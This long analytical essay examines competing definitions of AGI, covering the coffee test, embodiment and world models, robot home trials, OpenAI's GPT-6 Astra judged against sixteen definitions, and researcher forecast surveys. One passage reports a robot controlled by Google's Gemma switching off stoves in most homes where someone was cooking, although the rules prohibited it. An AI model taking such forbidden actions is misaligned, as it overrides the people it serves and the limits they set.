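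philh, in *can claude teach me to make coffee*, separated the handling from everything else by playing the robot. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the instructions, and philh carried them out and sent back photographs. Claude mistook a blue mug for a black French press and cocoa for instant coffee. It settled for a saucepan because the kettle hadn't appeared in any photograph, and it never asked for a view of the whole kitchen. philh got a cup of coffee in the end, but only after giving Claude a good deal of help.

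One reader turned this into a rough time horizon. Claude made three mistakes that needed a person's help on a task that would take an experienced person about seven minutes, or one mistake every 2.3 minutes. If mistakes come at random, the chance of getting through $t$ minutes without one is $e^{-t/2.3}$, which falls to 50% at 1.6 minutes, the estimated horizon. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single attempt in one kitchen, and the reader's range ran from 33 seconds to 8 minutes. Even 8 minutes is far below the horizon of about 12 hours that Opus 4.6, a somewhat later Anthropic model, had on software tasks.

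Other readers tried newer models in their own kitchens. One made coffee within six minutes by following instructions from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with at most one mistake. Another found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both failed, in one case because the model concluded that an espresso machine was broken after repeatedly directing its owner to the wrong button. These are anecdotes, and some kitchens were easier than others, but the results suggest that the best models of 2026 can sometimes do the mental part of the coffee test.

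### How definitions lost the physical world

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American. Greasing a car proved harder than he expected. Moravec's paradox, named after Hans Moravec, is that machines often struggle with tasks people find easy, such as turning a doorknob, yet easily do arithmetic, which people find hard. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how difficult they are.

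According to Melanie Mitchell, after robots proved clumsy, the definition of AGI narrowed to mastery of cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer connected to the internet. Science News describes a further narrowing to only the economically valuable part of that computer work.

Mitchell is probably right about the general direction, although Turing had already left the body out in 1950 and Gubrud's 1997 definition included running a mine. The narrower definitions also let anyone test software without buying a robot, and let forecasters judge progress in AI without also predicting the price of motors and batteries.

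When its definition covers only cognitive abilities, "AGI" means less than many listeners assume. Mitchell said in Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025) that a system could have every ability in such a definition and still not fix your plumbing or reroof your house. Dropping a group of tasks from the definition also brings AGI closer without any improvement in the machines. Mitchell expected people to "redefine it into existence" by choosing a definition that fitted whatever they had built by the end of 2025.

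People who want to restore a physical requirement to the definition of AGI may mean that the word "AGI" implies having a body, that a system can't understand the world without one, or that AI won't have the expected economic effects without robots. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

### A body as part of the definition

If AGI means a machine that can do what people can do, leaving out what they do with their hands looks arbitrary. Cooking, nursing and repairing a roof all take intelligence as well as strength. Physical tasks are also a good test, because nobody can list in advance everything that might be in a stranger's kitchen.

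Stephen Hawking could not have made a cup of coffee for most of his career, yet nobody doubted his general intelligence. A definition that requires a working body would exclude him. He could have told another person how to make the coffee, which is what philh asked of Claude. A sensible definition could therefore require a system to be able to direct a body well without having one of its own.

Engineers already treat a robot body as something they can attach to an AI model. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes software that isn't specific to any task but lets OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated household robot with an arm on a wheeled base. The simulation also gives the software the code that decides whether a task has succeeded, which wouldn't be available in a real kitchen.

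A system that can only direct a body in words still lacks part of what people know. A waiter carrying a full tray makes constant small corrections that no one could dictate in time. Whether to call this skill intelligence is largely a matter of choice, and a forecaster can avoid the argument by giving separate dates for a system that can direct a body in words and one that can control a body skilfully.

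### Learning about the world without touching it

The claim that understanding needs bodily experience can be tested against evidence. *Defining AI Agents* summarises the roboticist Rodney Brooks as arguing in the 1980s that intelligence is situated in the world rather than in theorems, and that it develops through interaction with the world. The best reason to believe this is that acting lets a learner run experiments. By watching, a child might notice that a lamp comes on when a parent enters the room, but flipping the switch shows the child what causes the light.

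LeCun's argument is different, because it requires richer data but not necessarily a body. He wants AI to have a world model, which predicts what its surroundings will do and what its own actions will change. In symbols, it is a function

$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the present state of the surroundings, $a_t$ is a possible action and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state. A robot with a good $f$ can compare tilting a jug by 30 degrees with tilting it by 60 before it moves, and choose the action that leaves the water in the cup. LeCun would train such a model largely on video and other sensory data, since people rarely write down how fast water leaves a tilted jug. He would also have it predict a simplified description of the scene instead of every pixel, because nobody can predict each ripple.

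The reply is that text contains a lot of knowledge about causes, and a system that predicts text well may have to model whatever the text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position. So it had formed a representation of the board and was using it to predict moves. But an Othello board has only 64 squares and the game has exact rules, so the result doesn't show that text contains enough detail to model a kitchen.

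The strongest version of the claim, that a system must learn through its own body, looks wrong. People blind from birth learn a lot about colour and sight from conversation, though they have other senses to build on. Current models train on images as well as text, and an agent can experiment inside a computer without limbs. LeCun's more modest claim, that text alone leaves out too much of what a system needs for physical work, is much more plausible.

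Tests of robots that use world models have not yet settled the question. *CheckVLA* (2026) adds a world model to a robot's control software to check actions as the robot carries them out. Its average success rate on simulated household tasks was 36.1%, 19.2 percentage points above one well-known system but only 0.2 points above another. The systems also differ in their training data, so these comparisons don't show how much the world model contributed.

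### What "understanding" could mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "understand". It can mean using knowledge reliably when the situation changes. Mitchell gives two examples in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026). Tesla drivers reported that the self-driving software kept braking at one spot on a highway, where a billboard showed a police officer holding up a stop sign. In the other example, a robot that can load a dishwasher should also recognise that the plates need rinsing again if a dog licks them. An examiner can test this kind of understanding by changing the situation and watching what the system does.

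Understanding can also mean having an internal model of causes, which is harder to test. An examiner can ask the system what would happen if someone intervened, or can inspect and alter its internal state, as Li and colleagues did with a model trained on Othello moves. Large models are much harder to interpret than small ones, so failing to find a causal model inside a large one is weak evidence that it has none.

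A third meaning is conscious experience, such as knowing what coffee tastes like. No known test of behaviour can establish this, because a system trained on millions of descriptions of coffee can write another whether or not it has ever experienced anything. A forecaster who includes experience in the definition of AGI will have no way to tell when AGI has arrived.

The first meaning is the easiest to measure. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Humanity's First Exam* with 136 simple questions and three variants of each, 544 in all. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept an original question only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one of the AI models used in preparing the exam failed it.

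The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. In a stricter test, a model had to answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The same five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right on one try, so the best models are more accurate than a typical person on questions chosen partly because earlier models had failed them. People did not take the 16-answer test, and they might well do worse on it.

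Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, according to an AI model that classified the errors. A second AI model put the share at 72%. Because 58% of the questions include an image, this share would be large even if the models' perception were fairly good. Still, the figures imply that wrong answers were about twice as common on questions with images as on those without. The most frequent mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Both skills matter when looking for a mug in a crowded cupboard. The 73% covers all 18 models, so it reflects the weaker ones, which made more errors, more than the best.

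More reasoning does little to help models with vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on the 16-answer test fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. In contrast to the models, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms, much as Moravec would have expected.

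AI models also have trouble inferring what the camera doesn't show. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks that call for intuition. It attributed 53% to perception and 41% to inferring something the picture doesn't show, such as an earlier event or the number of objects behind an obstacle. Only 5% came from faulty logic. The dishwasher example requires inferring an earlier event, since a robot that arrives after the dog has left sees only plates.

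### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The closest large trial to the coffee test took place in September 2026, when the robot maker Figure sent humanoid robots into 30 homes it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), which also says the evaluation was blind.

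Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the robots were working "without any new training", which is accurate but easy to misread. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"* (2026) explains that Figure had already trained the robots on all three chores in other places, and only the homes and the objects were new. To succeed, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure.

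Figure also tested a version with the same hardware and training on the chores, but without earlier training on a large set of recordings of human behaviour. It succeeded only 9% of the time. This supports the Queensland Brain Institute's view that robots are already agile enough for housework but are bad at making sense of the world. The recordings were of people, so a machine can evidently learn a good deal about handling objects from someone else's bodily experience. Figure used no text in this earlier training, which fits LeCun's view that physical skill has to come from other data.

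A 56% success rate is impressive in a home the robot has never entered, but too low for a household servant. If each chore succeeds or fails independently, a robot given three will finish all of them about 18% of the time. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) also sees a substantial gap between these results and dependable household work. The trial also left out hot liquid and conversation with a householder, both of which the coffee test requires.

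Other robots have had similar trouble with new surroundings. In *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), success at folding towels fell from 67% to 43% when the robot, the workspace or the placement of objects differed from those in training. A mobile robot in *Look Before You Move* (2026) completed 38% of its tasks from start to finish after learning only in simulation. But Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that its model could combine skills from different tasks to use kitchen appliances that were new to it.

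The people in a home may be as hard to deal with as the objects. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Google's Gemma model as the controller of a robot and connected appliances in simulated homes. Gemma succeeded in 42.0% of 174 combinations of home and task, compared with the 60.3% expected from its results on the same tasks in the main test house. In seven of the eight new homes where someone was cooking, it switched off the stove, which the rules prohibited. A robot could therefore make good coffee and still disrupt what people in the home are doing. Gemma is a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

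*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is already betting on humanoid robots to clean homes as a service. Work in paying customers' homes may be a better test than work in rented houses, provided the company discloses how often a person has to step in.

### Whether the economic effects need robots

The claim that AI needs robots to transform the economy doesn't depend on what intelligence is. Take the economy from the discussion of OpenAI's charter, with 40 people working at computers and 60 working with their hands. Suppose AI takes over all the computer work and the 40 retrain for manual jobs. If every product needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, output can rise to at most 100/60, or about 1.67, times its old level, because all 100 people are then doing manual work. Beyond that point, more AI can't raise output without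 robots. This is the best argument for the claim, and it also applies to AI research, which needs people to build data centres.

However, the proportions are not really fixed. A better design can halve the labour needed to build a house, and software needs hardly any manual work. An increase of two-thirds would also be very large, since an economy growing at 2% a year takes about 26 years to grow that much. AI can also guide people through manual work, as Claude guided philh, which would let them do skilled work with less training.

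Large economic effects could come well before capable robots, but growth that continues long after AI has taken over the computer work probably requires them. AI researchers could shorten the delay by designing good robots quickly, but factories would still have to produce millions of them, and the first factories will need human workers.

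## GPT-6 Astra: one system judged by several definitions

By autumn 2026, AI had not taken over the economy or learned to do housework, but some definitions of AGI require neither. In September, two of the industry's best-known executives applied the term AGI to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and neither named a test. Researchers, journalists and analysts then judged the same model within a few weeks of each other, so differences in the AI can't explain most of their disagreement.

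### What Brockman and Huang said

Before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI "this blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He recalled that OpenAI had once expected its arrival to be a moment everyone would recognise. He thought "we're into the AGI era now" but didn't credit one model. It might be the previous one, Astra or the next, he said, but "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold".

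He was more direct with reporters at the launch on 3 September. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. But he also left it "up to the reader to decide", as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports.

Brockman was most impressed by computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, writes that he thought it could mark the start of the AGI era. An AI with this ability can use programs made for people, so engineers no longer have to write a separate connection to each one. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous best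 model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. This is a solid improvement in a very useful skill, but it doesn't seem to make Astra a different kind of system.

When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Nobody had to check such a declaration because the Microsoft agreement no longer included a panel to do so.

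Brockman had told Stratechery that he greatly admired Alan Turing's 1950 paper for replacing a vague question about intelligence with a test. But Brockman's own claim appeals to most people's thresholds and leaves each reader free to decide, which is much closer to the opinion poll that Turing dismissed as absurd than to a test.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September, in reply to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia made the chips used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang may still be right, but a supplier with so much to gain needs to give an argument, and he gave none. On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub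 Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. The first, in March, had a criterion that someone could check, unlike this one. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him about an AI that could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. That is a poor test of general intelligence, because hardly any person could pass it and an AI might pass it through a lucky fad.

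High benchmark scores don't seem to have been Huang's criterion either. Franzen reports that in August Nvidia announced that its own software, built around an AI model, had scored 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. Huang did not declare AGI then.

Within hours of the September post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

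### The evidence for Astra itself

On 10 September, AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, published a comparison of Astra with the tests researchers had proposed for general intelligence. The society found no generally accepted test. It also separated results for Astra from results for other models, a distinction missing from much of the public argument.

Astra was tested directly on benchmarks of reasoning, computer use, programming and science. Its scores ranged from near-perfect on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 to 41.4% on AutomationBench, with 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 games independently, but OpenAI reported most of the other figures itself.

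For Turing's imitation game, AGI Society cites only earlier GPT models. In the best-known trial, from 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a certain kind of character, the judges took it for the person 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time, far below the 70% maximum Turing predicted. Astra could very probably do as well, but that is an inference from a weaker model's results.

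AGI Society also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, which Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed in 2001. A machine passes if it creates something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. The test was demanding when programmers wrote every rule. Passing the test now means much less, because nobody can trace most sentences from a large language model, good or bad, back to its design.

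Other proposals, including the coffee test and the Piaget-MacGyver Room, require a machine to have a body. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, it has to solve problems using only the objects it finds there. Astra's published scores are for work on a computer, so they are weak evidence of how it would do on either test.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus had his own list, which he cited in his reply to Huang. It comes from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, name ten tasks. Seven are within reach of ordinary people or competent professionals:

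- follow a new film, and know when to laugh
- answer questions about the characters and plot of a new novel
- write short biographies without making things up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description by someone who isn't an expert
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

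The other three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Brundage therefore breaks even on average only if the chance of success is 10 in 11, or about 91%. AGI Society describes success at eight tasks as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

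Only seven of the tasks are ordinary, so a system can't complete eight without at least one prize-worthy achievement, and nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which seems right as a criticism of the list. Marcus and Brundage openly took the tasks from essays about both AGI and intelligence that matches leading humans.

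The bet's judges have until the end of 2027, and the evidence for Astra was uneven in September. It was strongest for games. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, though these were far simpler than commercial games. The evidence was also good for proofs, because OpenAI had used Astra to put a major proof into checkable form. Astra might well manage the film and the novel. But it fails four in ten tasks on Terminal-Bench, so it can't be relied on to write 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and OpenAI announced no prize-worthy book or screenplay.

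### Sixteen verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to Astra as it stood in September 2026. "Untested" means that no published result shows whether Astra meets the definition, even if the answer seems likely. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence is missing because it has no pass mark.

| Definition | Requirement | What Astra showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in typed conversation | Earlier GPT models passed | Untested |
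| Gubrud, 1997 | Replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation | Results for computer work only | Untested |
| Agüera y Arcas | Do a wide range of things beyond its specific training | Mathematics, games, office software | Met |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not met |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Handle whole research projects alone | Staff still set OpenAI's research priorities | Not met |
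| Anthropic's threshold | Double the pace of AI progress through AI | METR studied Anthropic's models, not Astra | Untested |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Beat a team of the best human researchers | Staff still judged which ideas to pursue | Not met |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match top experts at virtually all mental tasks | Superb mathematics, patchy office work | Not met |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% on ten mental abilities | No full score | Untested |
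| ARC Prize | Learn anything people can, as efficiently | 99.9% on hidden games | Untested |
| Bennett's artificial scientist | Adapt at least as generally as a human scientist | Little evidence outside a computer | Untested |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Match the median skilled adult at most mental tasks | High scores, but no comparison across the full range | Untested |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Do every mental task that people typically can | No lasting learning on the job | Not met |
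| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Controlled a simulated household robot | Untested |
| Marcus and Brundage | Do eight of ten tasks | Good evidence for two | Not met |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Learn, collaborate and build tools under close supervision | Wrote its own software tools during the games | Met |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The 41.4% on AutomationBench would count less against Astra if people did no better on the same tasks, and OpenAI reported the figure without a human score. But the charter also counts physical work, and employers were still paying people for most kinds of computer work.

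Astra meets two of the sixteen definitions, and both are lenient. To its credit, Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, a year before it had a model to apply them to. But a system at its lowest stage of AGI acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is close to what the field's founders meant by narrow AI. Forrester also concedes that Astra stops learning when a session ends and can't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

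Half of the verdicts are "untested". Someone with enough money could settle most of these, for example by giving Astra the full set of psychological tests or putting it in charge of a robot in a real kitchen. So part of September's dispute came from missing measurements rather than vague language. Taking those measurements would not produce agreement on AGI, though, because people would still have to choose a definition.

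### What the mathematics shows

On 8 September, five days after Astra's release, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that the speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours (roughly a century of running time for a single agent).

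Astra did not find the proof. AGI Society reports that OpenAI credited it to an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra then formalised the proof, which means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. However well Astra did this, the discovery of the proof shouldn't count as evidence that Astra is AGI.

Whether the proof counts as evidence therefore depends on the claim. Huang said that AGI had arrived with Astra, which the proof doesn't directly support. Brockman's "we're there" could also mean that OpenAI as a company had reached AGI, in which case we should judge its best internal model. The Marcus–Brundage bet is about "AI systems" in the plural, so the proof might count as the prize-worthy discovery if the judges accept mathematics as science.

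Astra was an exceptional mathematician even without credit for Navier–Stokes. It had a near-perfect FrontierMath score and had helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, as Axios reports. Crediting it with Navier–Stokes as well would change few verdicts in the table.

Superhuman mathematics barely matters under the charter, because only a few thousand of the more than 160 million workers in the United States have the job title of mathematician. It doesn't help a system pass the coffee test either. It is irrelevant to Legg's minimal AGI, because typical people can't do research mathematics, but it is a real step towards his full AGI, which must match the greatest human minds.

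The proof matters more for definitions based on learning or research. An unsolved problem is unfamiliar by definition, so a system that solves one has gone beyond its training examples. Astra used a century of agent time, though, so it may not have done this efficiently. The proof is also some evidence that AI can do AI research, which uses a good deal of mathematics. But AI research also relies on experiments on large models, which give much slower feedback than a proof checker.

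The achievement impresses people because they infer other abilities from it, and for a human mathematician that inference is sound. Someone who could solve the Navier–Stokes problem could also learn a filing system, notice that a colleague is lying, and remember both a week later. AI systems have gained these abilities separately.

### Already here, nearly here, or badly named

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI already existed, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, because predicting words well takes a lot of knowledge about the world. Musser notes that this isn't true of people, since brain damage can destroy someone's language and leave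 their mathematics or chess intact. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not as cleanly separated in language models.

The position is consistent, since a person who comes last in all ten events of a decathlon is still an all-rounder. But if AGI has existed since the first large language models, its arrival had few of the consequences that made people care about it. Todd, writing before Astra, worried that people who hear that AGI is already here may ask why so little has changed, and then expect little from the more capable systems to come.

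Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Matching Goertzel at whatever he asks of it is a much higher standard than matching Legg's typical person. The Navier–Stokes proof also makes his point about creativity harder to maintain for AI in general, though the proof's originality is disputed. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

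The lack of lasting learning is a stronger reason to say that Astra is missing something. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in the model itself or in written notes is a detail, as long as it can learn and adapt to its user. That is reasonable, but a system that relies on notes still has to show that it can learn. A company could test this by giving Astra a job for six months and seeing whether it needed less correction at the end than at the beginning.

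Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident there were "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is probably right, since even the later GPT-6.2 Astra could not reliably answer every easy question in Humanity's First Exam. Whether such failures matter depends on the definition. Under Legg's definition, a single such failure disqualifies a system, while an employer applying OpenAI's charter could overlook several. People also reliably make some silly mistakes, such as falling for optical illusions they have seen many times.

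Marcus agrees with Walsh that Astra isn't AGI. But in the online discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes his early reaction that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". Marcus also felt vindicated because Astra explicitly builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he had campaigned for.

Other critics, including Melanie Mitchell, blame the term AGI. Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that no definition was stable enough to judge Astra against. She also objected to the charter's standard because it neglects things like care and ethical judgement, and because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

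In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down". She proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. AIs would qualify if, after every human died, they could keep the power on, repair and replace their chips, and go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. Astra clearly had not reached this point. Cotra's milestone is much clearer than definitions that use phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks", because it describes a consequence. The drawback is that meeting it depends on how many robots people have built and put to work, as well as on how capable the AI is.

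### Whether the sceptics moved the threshold

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, and in September he turned to the ten tasks, which require more.

Marcus (2022) had earlier offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on AGI, which required a system to do three of five tasks: the film, the novel, the bug-free code, the mathematical proofs, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The 2024 list kept the first four, dropped the cooking, and added six more, including the three prize-worthy achievements. It is clearly harder overall, and Astra would have a fair chance of passing the 2022 version. So Marcus did raise the threshold, but almost two years before Astra existed, and the definition he signed in 2025 lowered it again.

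Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived can also grow without anyone changing their definition. In 2015 no AI could write a decent essay, solve a research problem or book a haircut, so no system met any definition of AGI. Once some of these abilities arrived before others, systems began to meet some definitions but not others. Brockman recalls that OpenAI had expected a moment everyone would recognise, which fits this explanation well.

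The criteria people wrote down beforehand can distinguish the two explanations. If sceptics keep moving the threshold, their criteria should get stricter after a machine meets them. If the boundary was always vague, people who keep their old criteria should still disagree with one another. Most of the criteria in the table predate Astra, and they conflict, so the vague boundary probably explains more of September's dispute.

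The imitation game is the clearest case of a threshold that people abandoned after a machine passed it. They had a good reason, since GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in five minutes of chat but could not do most people's jobs. However, sceptics can find a reason like that after each new success and never have to admit being wrong. A good safeguard is to say in advance which result would be enough. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, but it did not say what would.

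Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it. OpenAI set a demanding standard in its 2018 charter, but by 2026 its president was leaving readers to decide for themselves. OpenAI has loosened its standard at least as much as Marcus has tightened his.

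## How the choice of definition moves the forecast date

The choice of definition determines whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, and it can also move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116.

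### Every task and every occupation

The survey's 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the people invited, had all recently published in one of six leading AI venues. The question about tasks went to 1,714 of them and the one about occupations to 774. Grace and colleagues assigned these questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI.

The first event in the survey was "high-level machine intelligence", reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second was "full automation of labor", reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

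Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The two average curves reach 50% in 2047 and 2116.

The forecasts place full automation of labor after high-level machine intelligence, which is inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do everything a surgeon or a roofer does at work. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. It might come earlier, since a machine can be better at a job overall while remaining worse at one small part of it, and some tasks people do are unpaid.

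This was not a fluke of one year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the same pattern among 352 researchers surveyed in 2016. The journal version of the newer paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the dates from three surveys, from which the gaps follow:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
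| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. People asked about occupations had just estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just pictured a very hard case probably led them to give a later date for "all occupations". The people asked about tasks never had to picture the hardest task. This seems the most likely explanation, though nobody has tested it.

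Respondents evidently didn't see physical work as the main obstacle to automation. When they named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. This counts against another possible explanation, that "occupation" made people think of physical work and "task" didn't.

Some respondents may also have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, even though the survey's wording excludes deployment. Language models did most of the drafting, but people checked the report and the mistake remained, so respondents halfway through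 a long questionnaire could easily have made it too.

The wording of the question changes the forecast even when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents received probabilities, such as 50%, and estimated the number of years. The other half received periods, such as 20 years, and estimated the probability. For high-level machine intelligence, the first method gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second gave the same chance within 34. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, and the 2047 date combines the two.

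One way to tell a wording effect from a real difference in target is to try to describe a world where one event has happened and the other hasn't. Nobody can describe a world where machines can do every task but not every occupation, so a real difference in target can't explain why the date for occupations is later. But it is easy to describe a world where software does all mental work and no robot can wire a house, so a forecaster who gives different dates for those two events is answering different questions.

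### Surveys since 2023

The 2023 dates are now mostly of historical interest. The same researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and OpenAI's agents solved one in less than three. One wrong forecast doesn't show that 2047 is wrong for every task, but the researchers answered when GPT-4 was a few months old. In the year before they answered, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had moved 13 years earlier.

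The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its 2026 panel gave 2050 as the date for AI that outdoes top experts at most non-physical work. That date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of such AI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

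Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%, and the chance by 2065 is 80% of 75%, or 60%. The chance therefore reaches 50% about halfway between those dates, around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave the same 80% and a date of 2047 under the assumption.

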